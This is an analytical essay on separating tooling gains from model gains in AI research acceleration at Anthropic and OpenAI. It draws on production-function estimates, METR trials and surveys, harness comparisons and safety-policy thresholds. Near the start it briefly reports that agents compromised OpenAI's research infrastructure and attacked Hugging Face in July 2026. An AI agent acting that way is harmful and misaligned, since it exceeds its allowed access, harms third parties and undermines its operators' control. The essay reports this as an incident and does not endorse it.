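Human review is usually the first limit. Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI called code review a growing constraint in September 2025, when Codex had just gained the ability to review changes automatically. The volume of work to review has grown enormously since then. A small example from mathematics illustrates the burden. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, which a computer can check. Most claims in AI research have no such check, so a person has to read them.

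Unattended agents also need security controls, which offset some of the time that longer runs save. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and restored it with much tighter restrictions. Reinforcement learning activity fell sharply while teams adapted.

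Compute is also scarce. When the cluster is full, ten more experiments only make the queue longer, and somebody has to choose which ones run first.

People still mostly choose the direction of research. Between January and September 2026, contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, rose 77 per cent, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. OpenAI links the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the July incident, all of which reflect people's decisions about what mattered. A poor choice of direction wastes more compute when there are more agents, since they can fill a cluster with well-run experiments on a question that wasn't worth asking. People may not keep their advantage in choosing directions, and one researcher told OpenAI they had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

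## How a tooling gain becomes faster research

More agent-hours and more merged code speed up progress only to the extent that they help researchers find better ways to build models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality. Even if the new code were as good as the old, research would not go eight times faster, because faster coding does not speed up choosing experiments, interpreting results or talking to colleagues.

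### From code to researcher uplift

In a July 2026 note, Kwa converted the eightfold figure into an estimate of researcher uplift. The tool is a production function, an equation economists use to relate the inputs of some process to its output. In the simplest version, called Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's output Y depends on code C and everything else E:

Y = C^b × E^(1 − b),

where b is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, and doubling only the code gives less than that.

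Suppose AI makes an hour of coding g times as productive. A researcher who codes for a share t of the week then produces g × t of code and 1 − t of everything else. Under this equation the best choice is t = b, however large g is. The researcher therefore divides the week as before, the other work stays the same, and code output grows by a factor M (not the model M of the earlier harness formula) that equals g. Dividing the new output by the old one gives the researcher uplift:

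U = M^b.

With b = 0.5 and M = 8, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values colleagues found reasonable. If researchers instead spent 30 per cent of their time coding, the same eightfold growth would give an uplift of 1.87, and at 70 per cent it would give 4.29.

A tooling gain raises M, the amount of code researchers merge relative to what they merged before AI. Suppose a company starts at M = 4. Over a summer, its researchers fix slow builds, give their agents searchable logs and let other agents do the first round of review, all without changing the model, and M doubles to 8. With b = 0.5, U rises from 2 to 2.83, so doubling code output makes each researcher about 41 per cent more productive.

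Tools for non-coding work can speed up research too, although a count of merged lines would not include their effect. Kwa calculates that if AI also made non-coding work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. A data agent that finds the right table in a minute could contribute this way without writing any code the company ships.

### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

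Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better tools don't supply more of it. For this step Kwa borrows a formula from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at that AI safety organisation, estimates the speed of research as

U^0.55 × K^0.45,

where K is the growth in compute for experiments. If K stays at 1, the speed is U^0.55. In the example, it rises from 2^0.55 = 1.46 to 2.83^0.55 = 1.77, a gain of 21 per cent. Work that took the company twelve months before the summer would now take about ten. If the next model is three months away, the new tools are worth nearly three extra weeks of research at the old speed.

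Doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. With b = 0.5, code output would have to exceed twelve times its pre-AI level. Kwa is interested in a doubling because Anthropic uses one to define dramatic acceleration.

However, Greenblatt's formula covers only algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more out of the same compute. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which don't grow just because researchers work faster. The overall pace is then

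(2/3) × U^0.55 + 1/3.

The summer's tooling gain raises the speed at which models improve from 1.31 to 1.51 times the baseline, and reaching 2 times takes an uplift of about 5.3. Kwa's uplift of 3.5 is therefore enough to double algorithmic progress but too low to double the speed of model improvement.

The exponents are guesses as well. Greenblatt considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible for labour, and the answer changes enormously between them.

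| Exponent on labour | Algorithmic progress at U = 2 | Algorithmic progress at U = 2.83 | U that doubles algorithmic progress | U that doubles the overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 10.1 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.46 | 1.77 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.07 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

In practice, compute is also growing. According to Kwa, it triples every year, which alone would multiply the speed of research by about 1.6 a year (3^0.45). Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to buy more compute, because otherwise they would have to wait for chips to test their ideas. But if the summer's doubling of code came from running many more agents, and those agents used a tenth of the chips available for experiments, the speed of research would reach only 1.69 instead of 1.77.

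### When code can and cannot replace other work

The Cobb-Douglas equation assumes that extra code can make up for a shortage of other work to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case, and higher if one easily replaces the other. For any σ other than 1, Kwa uses

U = [b × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1).

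Nobody has measured σ for AI research, but it turns out to matter very little once M is 8.

| σ | Growth in code per hour of coding (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor replacement for thinking (σ = 0.5), researchers respond to faster coding by doing less of it. To produce eight times the code, each hour of coding must then yield 23 times as much. Researchers benefit mainly because they can spend 83 per cent of the week on other work instead of 50. If code replaces other work easily (σ = 2), they code nearly all week, and a fivefold gain per hour is enough to produce eight times the code. The uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases.

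Kwa rules out values of σ far below 0.5. If σ were 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would be spending only 3.5 per cent of their time on code, and if it were 0, their code output could have at most doubled.

The steadiness is partly a coincidence. For values of σ near 1, the effect of σ on U is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, which is zero when M = e², or about 7.4, and so is small at M = 8. At M = 4, the same equations give an uplift of 2.14 for σ = 0.5 and 1.87 for σ = 2. Going from four times the code to eight times therefore raises uplift by 28 per cent if σ = 0.5 and by 56 per cent if σ = 2. So even if 2.8 is a solid estimate of how much AI helps overall, the estimate of what one round of better tools adds is much less certain.

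Kwa also dropped the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. AI probably helps more with a throwaway plotting script than with the core of a training run. If low-stakes code took between 30 and 90 per cent of coding time before AI, and high-stakes code gets a much smaller boost, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

### Wordy code, barely useful code and badly spent time

All of this takes the eightfold figure at face value, and Kwa gives three reasons not to.

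AI may write more lines to do the same job. In an early 2025 METR trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and their code changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with AI. Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 would shrink the eightfold growth to about 4.4-fold, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. But Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then reached 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the later growth must have another cause.

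Much of the extra code may also have little value. People at METR have used agents to build a web page showing how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa gives a way to estimate the minimum value of such work. If an agent makes a task 25 times faster, and a sensible person chooses to spend an hour on it, that hour must be worth about as much as an hour of core work. Each hour the task would have taken by hand could then be worth as little as 1/25 of an hour of core work.

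The argument about the floor and the formulas for uplift both assume that people choose sensibly, which Kwa calls "somewhat dubious". Writing code with agents is often fun, and convenience or company policy may also push people towards it. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI becomes more helpful, whereas wordiness is closer to a constant factor.

Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents at Anthropic was probably above 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, gives the caveats more weight. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real growth is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of about 1.6 under the simple formula. Rush also objects to updating so much on a single metric, and worries more than Kwa does about whom Anthropic counts as a contributor.

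### Timing developers with and without AI

A trial can measure the time work takes directly, without production functions. In METR's first trial, between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), though the developers believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

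That result comes from the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18 per cent less time and the new recruits 4 per cent less. These are speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04 times, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

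METR thinks the trial probably understates the gain, because the developers who get the most from AI were the least willing to give it up. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that an agent could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

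Agents that work in parallel make tasks even harder to time. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while it runs can't easily report how long either took. The previous section's arithmetic suggests that much of the gain from longer runs comes from this overlap, so a trial that times one task at a time is poorly suited to measuring it.

METR (2026) also tried a cheaper method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task, then compared those estimates with the time the staff spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and they apply only to tasks that people chose to give to Claude Code.

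### Asking people how much AI helps

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more value they produced with it. The median reported speedup was 3x. The median answers to three versions of the value question were between 1.4x and 2x.

Jobs like the dashboard, which nobody needed much, probably explain part of the gap. In METR's example, an academic spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by speed, the academic is 3.9 times as productive (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). Kwa's formulas need the value figure because they estimate how much more research gets done.

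Even the value figures rest on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI, and such guesses can be badly wrong. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine public work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample is also skewed, as only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied.

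The median respondent recalled a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the estimates for 2026 are more likely to be too high than too low.

Anthropic's staff polls have the same weakness and less detail. The polls for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each covered fewer than 20 people. In March 2026, the median estimate from 130 research staff was about 4 times the output with Mythos Preview, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that the median was 2 times for Opus 4.6 in February and doubts the absolute size of the gain. METR recommends asking managers about their teams instead, and actually taking AI tools away from some respondents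 for a month to see what they would give up to keep them.

### The sceptical reading

Greenblatt's best guess, made with low confidence, was that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic an uplift of about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. By the formulas above, an uplift of 1.55 would make algorithmic progress about 27 per cent faster and the overall pace about 18 per cent faster. Kwa's figure of 2.5 would make the overall pace about 44 per cent faster.

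Greenblatt defines uplift so that a value of 4 means Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without them. Having four times as many employees would be worth much less than this, and a fourfold speedup on last week's tasks could also be worth less. Greenblatt complains that Anthropic published its fourfold figure without the survey question, so readers can't tell which of these the staff had in mind.

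The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide for a similar reason. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that even 90 per cent would be less impressive than it sounds. Redwood Research guessed that the productivity boost would be under 2 times, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value.

Greenblatt doubts that the uplift is as large as reported, but expects a dramatic acceleration to take less uplift than Anthropic does. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift Anthropic had observed. Given the fourfold uplift in the poll, that means an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt's formula gives about 5, and a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives about 8. If Greenblatt is right, Anthropic's researchers were still far from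 doubling progress in April 2026, but much closer than Anthropic thought.

By autumn the estimates were far higher. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Cotra reasons that this would require better algorithms to arrive two to three times as fast, and that labour uplift has to be roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9. To sustain the pace, Cotra suggests an uplift of about 10, because researchers working faster also use up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff informally report about 12, which is consistent with this estimate, although developers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own speedup in the same kind of self-report.

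## Telling tooling gains from model gains

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but this finding does not show why. By October 2026, Anthropic's researchers had newer models and had also had a year to improve their harnesses, notes and working habits. To find out how much each contributed, a company has to change one while keeping the other fixed.

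### Two models in two harnesses

Suppose a company has an old and a new model, and an old and a new version of its harness. It runs all four combinations on the same engineering tasks, with the same token budget and number of attempts, and gets these (invented) success rates.

| | Old harness | New harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old model | 20% | 32% |
| New model | 35% | 55% |

The new harness adds 12 points to the old model's score. The new model scores 15 points more than the old one when both run in the old harness. If these gains added up, the new model in the new harness would reach 47 per cent. It reaches 55, so the other 8 points come from the combination. For example, the new harness might let an agent work alone for hours, and the old model might have been too unreliable to benefit from that.

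Companies usually launch a new model in their newest harness and compare its score with the score at the previous launch. Here that means comparing 55 with 20 and crediting all 35 points to the new model. But 12 of those points were available before the launch, as soon as the new harness was finished.

There is no single correct way to divide the 8 shared points. A company that upgraded the harness first would see 12 points from the harness and then 23 from the model, while one that upgraded the model first would see 15 from the model and then 20 from the harness. Averaging the two orders gives the harness 16 points and the model 19. This is a reasonable convention, but neither company would have seen those gains.

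The combination effect also depends on whether gains are added or multiplied. The new harness multiplies the old model's score by 1.6, and the new model multiplies the old harness's score by 1.75. Multiplying both gains gives 20 × 1.6 × 1.75 = 56 per cent, almost exactly the measured result. The 8 points are therefore about what one would expect if each upgrade raised the success rate by a fixed proportion, and they don't show that the new model and the new harness suit each other especially well.

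A small test can't measure the combination effect. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the standard error on the 8-point effect is about 9 points, and the company would need roughly 2,000 runs per cell to reduce it to 2 points. Running the same tasks in every cell reduces the noise somewhat.

Ye and colleagues published results in this layout for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, running each in a plain harness and in an evolved one. The models come from different companies, so they are not an old and a new version of the same model. USPTO is a chemistry benchmark on which the model has to work out which ingredients could produce a given molecule. The last column is the combination effect, calculated as in the invented example.

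| Benchmark | DeepSeek, plain → evolved | GPT, plain → evolved | Combination effect (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks) | 76.0 → 77.0 | 83.0 → 84.0 | 0 |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 75.0 → 91.1 | 96.4 → 94.6 | −17.9 |
| USPTO (chemistry) | 31.0 → 56.0 | 50.0 → 66.0 | −9.0 |

None of the three combination effects is positive. On AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Sol already solved 96.4 per cent of the tasks, so it had almost no room to improve. The USPTO figure comes from only 100 test tasks and could be noise. Still, the model gain and the harness gain can overlap. When they do, adding the harness gain measured on the weaker model to the stronger model's score overstates the total.

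Anthropic's kernel task comes closer to a test of successive models from one company. The experimental harness raised Opus 4.6's best speedup on it from 190-fold to 427-fold. If Mythos Preview's 399-fold speedup came from the standard harness, the only missing result is Mythos Preview in the experimental harness. On that assumption, the better harness raised the speedup by a factor of roughly 2.2 and the newer model by roughly 2.1. If the two gains multiplied, the missing result would be about 900-fold, though the chip's limits could keep it lower.

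### Models trained inside a harness

The four-cell test treats the model and the harness as separate, but a company can train a model on runs from its own harness. Ye and colleagues did this with a small model, and their experiment shows how behavior can move from the harness's software into the model's weights. A reviewing agent with access to the evolved harness's rules checked every step the small model proposed. It left sound steps unchanged and made the smallest workable correction to the others. For example, if the model declared a task finished too early, the reviewer could replace that message with a command that checked the work. The researchers then trained the small model on the corrected runs.

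After training, the model ran in a plain harness with no reviewer. On average, it recovered 82.3 per cent of the 28 behaviours that the evolved harness had produced and the untrained model had lacked. It also used 27 to 86 per cent fewer tokens per task.

Suppose the company in the invented example had trained its new model on runs from the new harness. The model would have learned some of the harness's methods and might score 44 per cent in the old harness instead of 35. The same calculation would then attribute 24 points to the model, 12 to the harness and −1 to the combination, even though some of the model's 24 points came from better tooling.

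Training can also distort the split the other way. A model trained to use one harness's tools may do badly with another's, so its score in the old harness may understate its ability. If the new model scored only 25 per cent in the old harness, the split would attribute 5 points to the model and 18 to the combination. Ye and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which changing the evaluation harness affected performance more than changing the training method did. Training on feedback from several harnesses did not help those agents in a minimal harness they had not seen.

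To remove the distortion, the company would have to train a second copy of the new model without any runs from the new harness, which is far too expensive at full scale. The most trustworthy of the four comparisons is therefore between the old model's scores in the two harnesses. If the old model's weights were fixed before anyone wrote the new harness, the harness can't have affected its training, and the 12-point difference is strictly a tooling gain.

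### Compute-equivalent gain

Twelve points on one benchmark can't be compared directly with five points on another. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase training compute to get the same rise in performance. Let S(C, H) be the score of a model trained with compute C and run in harness H. The gain from replacing H with a better harness H′ is then

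G = C′ / C, where C′ solves S(C′, H) = S(C, H′).

In the invented example, suppose the new model differs from the old one only in having ten times the training compute. In the old harness, the extra compute raised the score by 15 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, the new harness's 12-point gain on the old model is equivalent to using 10^(12/15), or about 6.3, times the compute. Its 20-point gain on the new model is equivalent to using about 22 times the compute, if the linear trend continues that far. A harness's compute-equivalent gain therefore depends on the model and the benchmark.

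Davidson and colleagues estimated from published results, without running new experiments, that most of the techniques they surveyed, including tool use, prompting and scaffolding, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. Those figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, which often had very little software around them, so it would be a mistake to apply them to today's agents. Harness papers from 2026 mostly report gains in benchmark points, and there seems to be no current estimate in terms of compute.

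Such an estimate would also be harder to make now. The method needs a curve showing how scores rise with compute alone, but successive models also differ in how their developers train them. Cotra writes that Anthropic has called some of its algorithmic improvements "compute multipliers" because they raise a model's ability as extra training compute would. A model's effective compute is then its actual training compute times all the multipliers. These multipliers use the same unit as the compute-equivalent gain, but Anthropic applies them to better training methods, whose effects end up in the weights.

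Harness gains are easier to compare with model gains when both are converted into time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) compared two pairs of Anthropic models, assuming each pair was two versions of the same underlying model. The versions were 1.6 to 1.7 points apart on an index that was rising by 29 points a year, so the difference equals about three weeks of progress. Similarly, if a company's models gain 15 points in six months in a fixed harness, a harness that adds 12 points equals nearly five months of model progress. If models start improving twice as fast, the same harness gain equals half as many months.

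### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the fullest outside evidence on the pace of progress inside a company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

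*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't public. METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could speed up other AI developers.

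The main evidence that remains public is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. The forecasting essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite worry about tuning, that Anthropic may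 optimise more heavily for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own index. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judged the overall rate to be about 2, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them as well as by when customers could, and it included models that Anthropic never released. This is important for seeing what happens between launches. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that a single jump at Mythos Preview, with no change in the underlying rate, could explain the data from public models alone. Adding recent internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

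But every point on the chart is a model. If Anthropic spent a month improving its build system and its agents' notes, that work would add no point to the chart that month. It would show up only later and indirectly, as a better model that arrived sooner than it otherwise would have. AECI therefore records progress between public launches, but only when it comes as new weights.

The timing of the acceleration could in principle help identify its cause. If better models were speeding up the research, the index should start to climb faster some time after each strong model reached the staff. Better tools and habits would produce a steadier change that didn't track model arrivals. dprkay expects a long delay before a new model affects progress, because training takes time and researchers have to learn how to use the model. dprkay also tried fitting several lines to METR's chart. A jump at Mythos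 Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the data quite well. So does a slope 1.69 times the earlier one, starting ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview arrived. The error bars are too wide to tell these apart, let alone to detect a gradual gain from tooling.

### What the 80 per cent includes

METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI, but stressed that this was subjective and uncertain. At the central estimate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

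"AI" here covers everything that makes agents more useful to Anthropic's researchers, including new weights, better harnesses, more agents and staff who have learned to use them. METR's public figures don't divide the 80 per cent among these. The redacted material might contain something closer to a breakdown, but Cotra notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, so outsiders can't check even the broader claim.

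The interviews don't separate tooling gains from model gains either. Brinsa reports that one researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas. That is good evidence that agents have removed an obstacle, but either a smarter model or a better harness could have removed it. Another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. The 12-fold uplift that staff reported comes from informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, about the most capable internal model. Staff would have been judging that model with all its current tools, and hardly any of them could say how much it would have helped them in last year's harness.

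Another possible explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning (training that rewards a model for working its way to correct answers) a year after OpenAI did, and that neither tools nor AI-assisted research contributed much. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because agents weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in 2024, but they did by a similar amount in late 2025.

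This is a serious objection, and it is consistent with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. METR claims that the cause has since changed, and that AI is now the main reason the faster rate continues. A chart with one bend can't show a change of cause, and Anthropic redacted the evidence that might show it.

Data from OpenAI has also led some people to doubt METR's conclusion. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a large effect too, since its models aren't far behind. Researchers at OpenAI had increased their token use roughly tenfold since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out by November. The argument has some force, but the number of experiments could also level out because the cluster was full, even if agents were making each experiment better designed.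 Still, the data suggests that much of the growth in agent use at OpenAI went into something other than running more experiments.

Anthropic may not need to separate tooling gains from model gains for its own policy. As Cotra describes it, the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration requires overall progress to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. A speedup from better tools counts as much as one from better weights. The distinction matters more for deciding when to check, since a company that gains mostly from new weights can check when they arrive, while one that gains from tools can reach the threshold in any month.

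### Anthropic's research automation index

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" is a more direct measure of AI's contribution. It rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the August figure. Unlike AECI, this share could rise in a month with no new model, because it measures the work Claude does rather than the model itself. For example, if researchers gave Claude better access to experiment logs, it might start to lead debugging tasks that it previously only helped with.

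The comparison between February and August can't separate the causes, because several models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, arrived in those six months while the harnesses and the researchers' habits also changed. A monthly series would be more useful, but only alongside the dates when staff got access to each model.

The definition of "leads" probably exaggerates the speed of the change. Claude leads a task only if it does most of the work, so if its share of a typical task grew from 40 to 60 per cent, the task would go from not counting to counting in full. When many tasks are just below that threshold, a modest improvement from any source can push a large number over it. The definition can also hide gains, because better tooling for tasks that Claude already leads would not change the index.

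Another problem is that the ratings come largely from Claude. If Anthropic used a newer Claude to rate the August work than the February work, part of the rise could reflect the change in rater. Anthropic could address this with little effort by having the same model rate a sample from both months and having people check some of its ratings.

Some forecasts nevertheless extend the trend. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. The forecast depends on how much of the rise came from better models, which has not been measured. If most of it came from researchers learning to hand over work that Claude could already do, the rise should slow once they have handed over everything suitable. If most of it came from better models, it could continue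 for as long as the models keep improving.

### Splitting the gains inside a company

No public source shows how much of a whole company's speedup comes from better tools and how much from better models. The research loops and harness experiments hold the model fixed, but only on particular tasks. METR's assessment and Anthropic's index cover the whole company, but models, tools and other factors all change at the same time.

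A company could run the four-cell test on its own staff. It would give a new model to half its teams at once and to the other half a month later. It would stagger a major harness change too, but divide the teams differently, so that for a few weeks some teams would have only the new model, some only the new harness, some both and some neither. It could then compare how long similar pieces of work took, or how many useful experiments each team finished.

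The teams that had to wait would go a month without the better model, which a company racing its competitors is unlikely to accept. The teams might also refuse to cooperate, as many developers did when METR asked them to work without AI. A month is also too short to show whether anyone's research led to a better model.

A company could more easily freeze one model and test it every month on the same set of real research tasks, in whatever harness its staff were using by then. Any clear rise in its scores would be a tooling gain, since the weights would be identical. The scores would probably understate the gain, because the frozen model couldn't benefit from tools that only a stronger model can use, but they would cover months in which the company released no model.

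## Why assessments tied to a model launch can miss tooling gains

Developers do most formal testing for automated research shortly before they release a new model, and the finding then stands until they test the next one. A company that tested one frozen model every month would see tooling gains as they arrived.

### GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 tuned for its coding agent, on 18 December 2025. The planned release triggered an assessment under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sets a "High" level for each kind of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes that level for AI self-improvement as equivalent to a performant mid-career research engineer.

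The testers then needed tasks and a harness. In one test, an agent with command-line tools and Python had to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made and pass hidden tests. Another used 30 machine learning competitions. In a third, the model had to replicate ten research papers from scratch, without web browsing. The fourth, which is most similar to the jump in training loss, used 20 real problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day, such as strange training metrics or subtle bugs. The model was given the code and the run records, and it had one graded attempt at each problem.

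GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher than any previous OpenAI model on replicating papers. It matched GPT-5.2 Thinking on the code changes. It matched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 20 problems but did worse than that model on the competitions. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach the High level.

That conclusion was probably right, but OpenAI didn't state how far below the level the model was or when it would check again. The same card includes a forecast that models would cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future", but no such forecast for self-improvement.

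How OpenAI counted successes also affects how much a later harness could change each score. OpenAI ran each hacking challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, but it reported pass@1 for the research papers and the 20 internal problems. A task that the model solves in one attempt out of ten adds 0.1 to a pass@1 score and about 0.72 to a pass@12 score (1 − 0.9^12). As the harness experiments showed, a better harness mostly makes single attempts more reliable, so a later harness could change the self-improvement scores most.

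OpenAI's tools kept changing after the release. By January its data agent was running on GPT-5.2, and Lopopolo's engineers had moved to the same model in the repository they had spent four months preparing. The December tests included no prepared repository, no search over the company's documents and no team of agents working in parallel. If OpenAI had added all of these in February without changing the weights, the December finding would have remained on record, with no launch to prompt a review.

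### What would reopen the question

Company policies and public rules differ in how they treat a better harness with the same weights. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework that September. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a safety and security chapter on how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

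| Document | Threshold for automated research | What prompts a new assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's policy | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation | A risk report every three to six months, plus an extra analysis for a model that is significantly more capable or risky than those already analysed |
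| OpenAI's framework | "High": an impact like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | A new frontier model, an agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, or a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model |
| Google DeepMind's framework | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost | Regular evaluations of the most powerful models, and an evaluation of any model that may be an exceptional advance |
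| EU Code of Practice | No fixed level; each developer defines its own risk tiers | A material change in the model's abilities or in the tools it can use, plus updates every six months for the most capable models |
| California's SB 53 | No fixed level; each developer sets its own thresholds | A new or substantially modified model, plus regular summaries of risk from internal use |

Tooling gains count towards the second half of Anthropic's threshold, which is about the speed of progress. Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both compute and algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. The earlier baseline rate must have lasted for at least three model generations.

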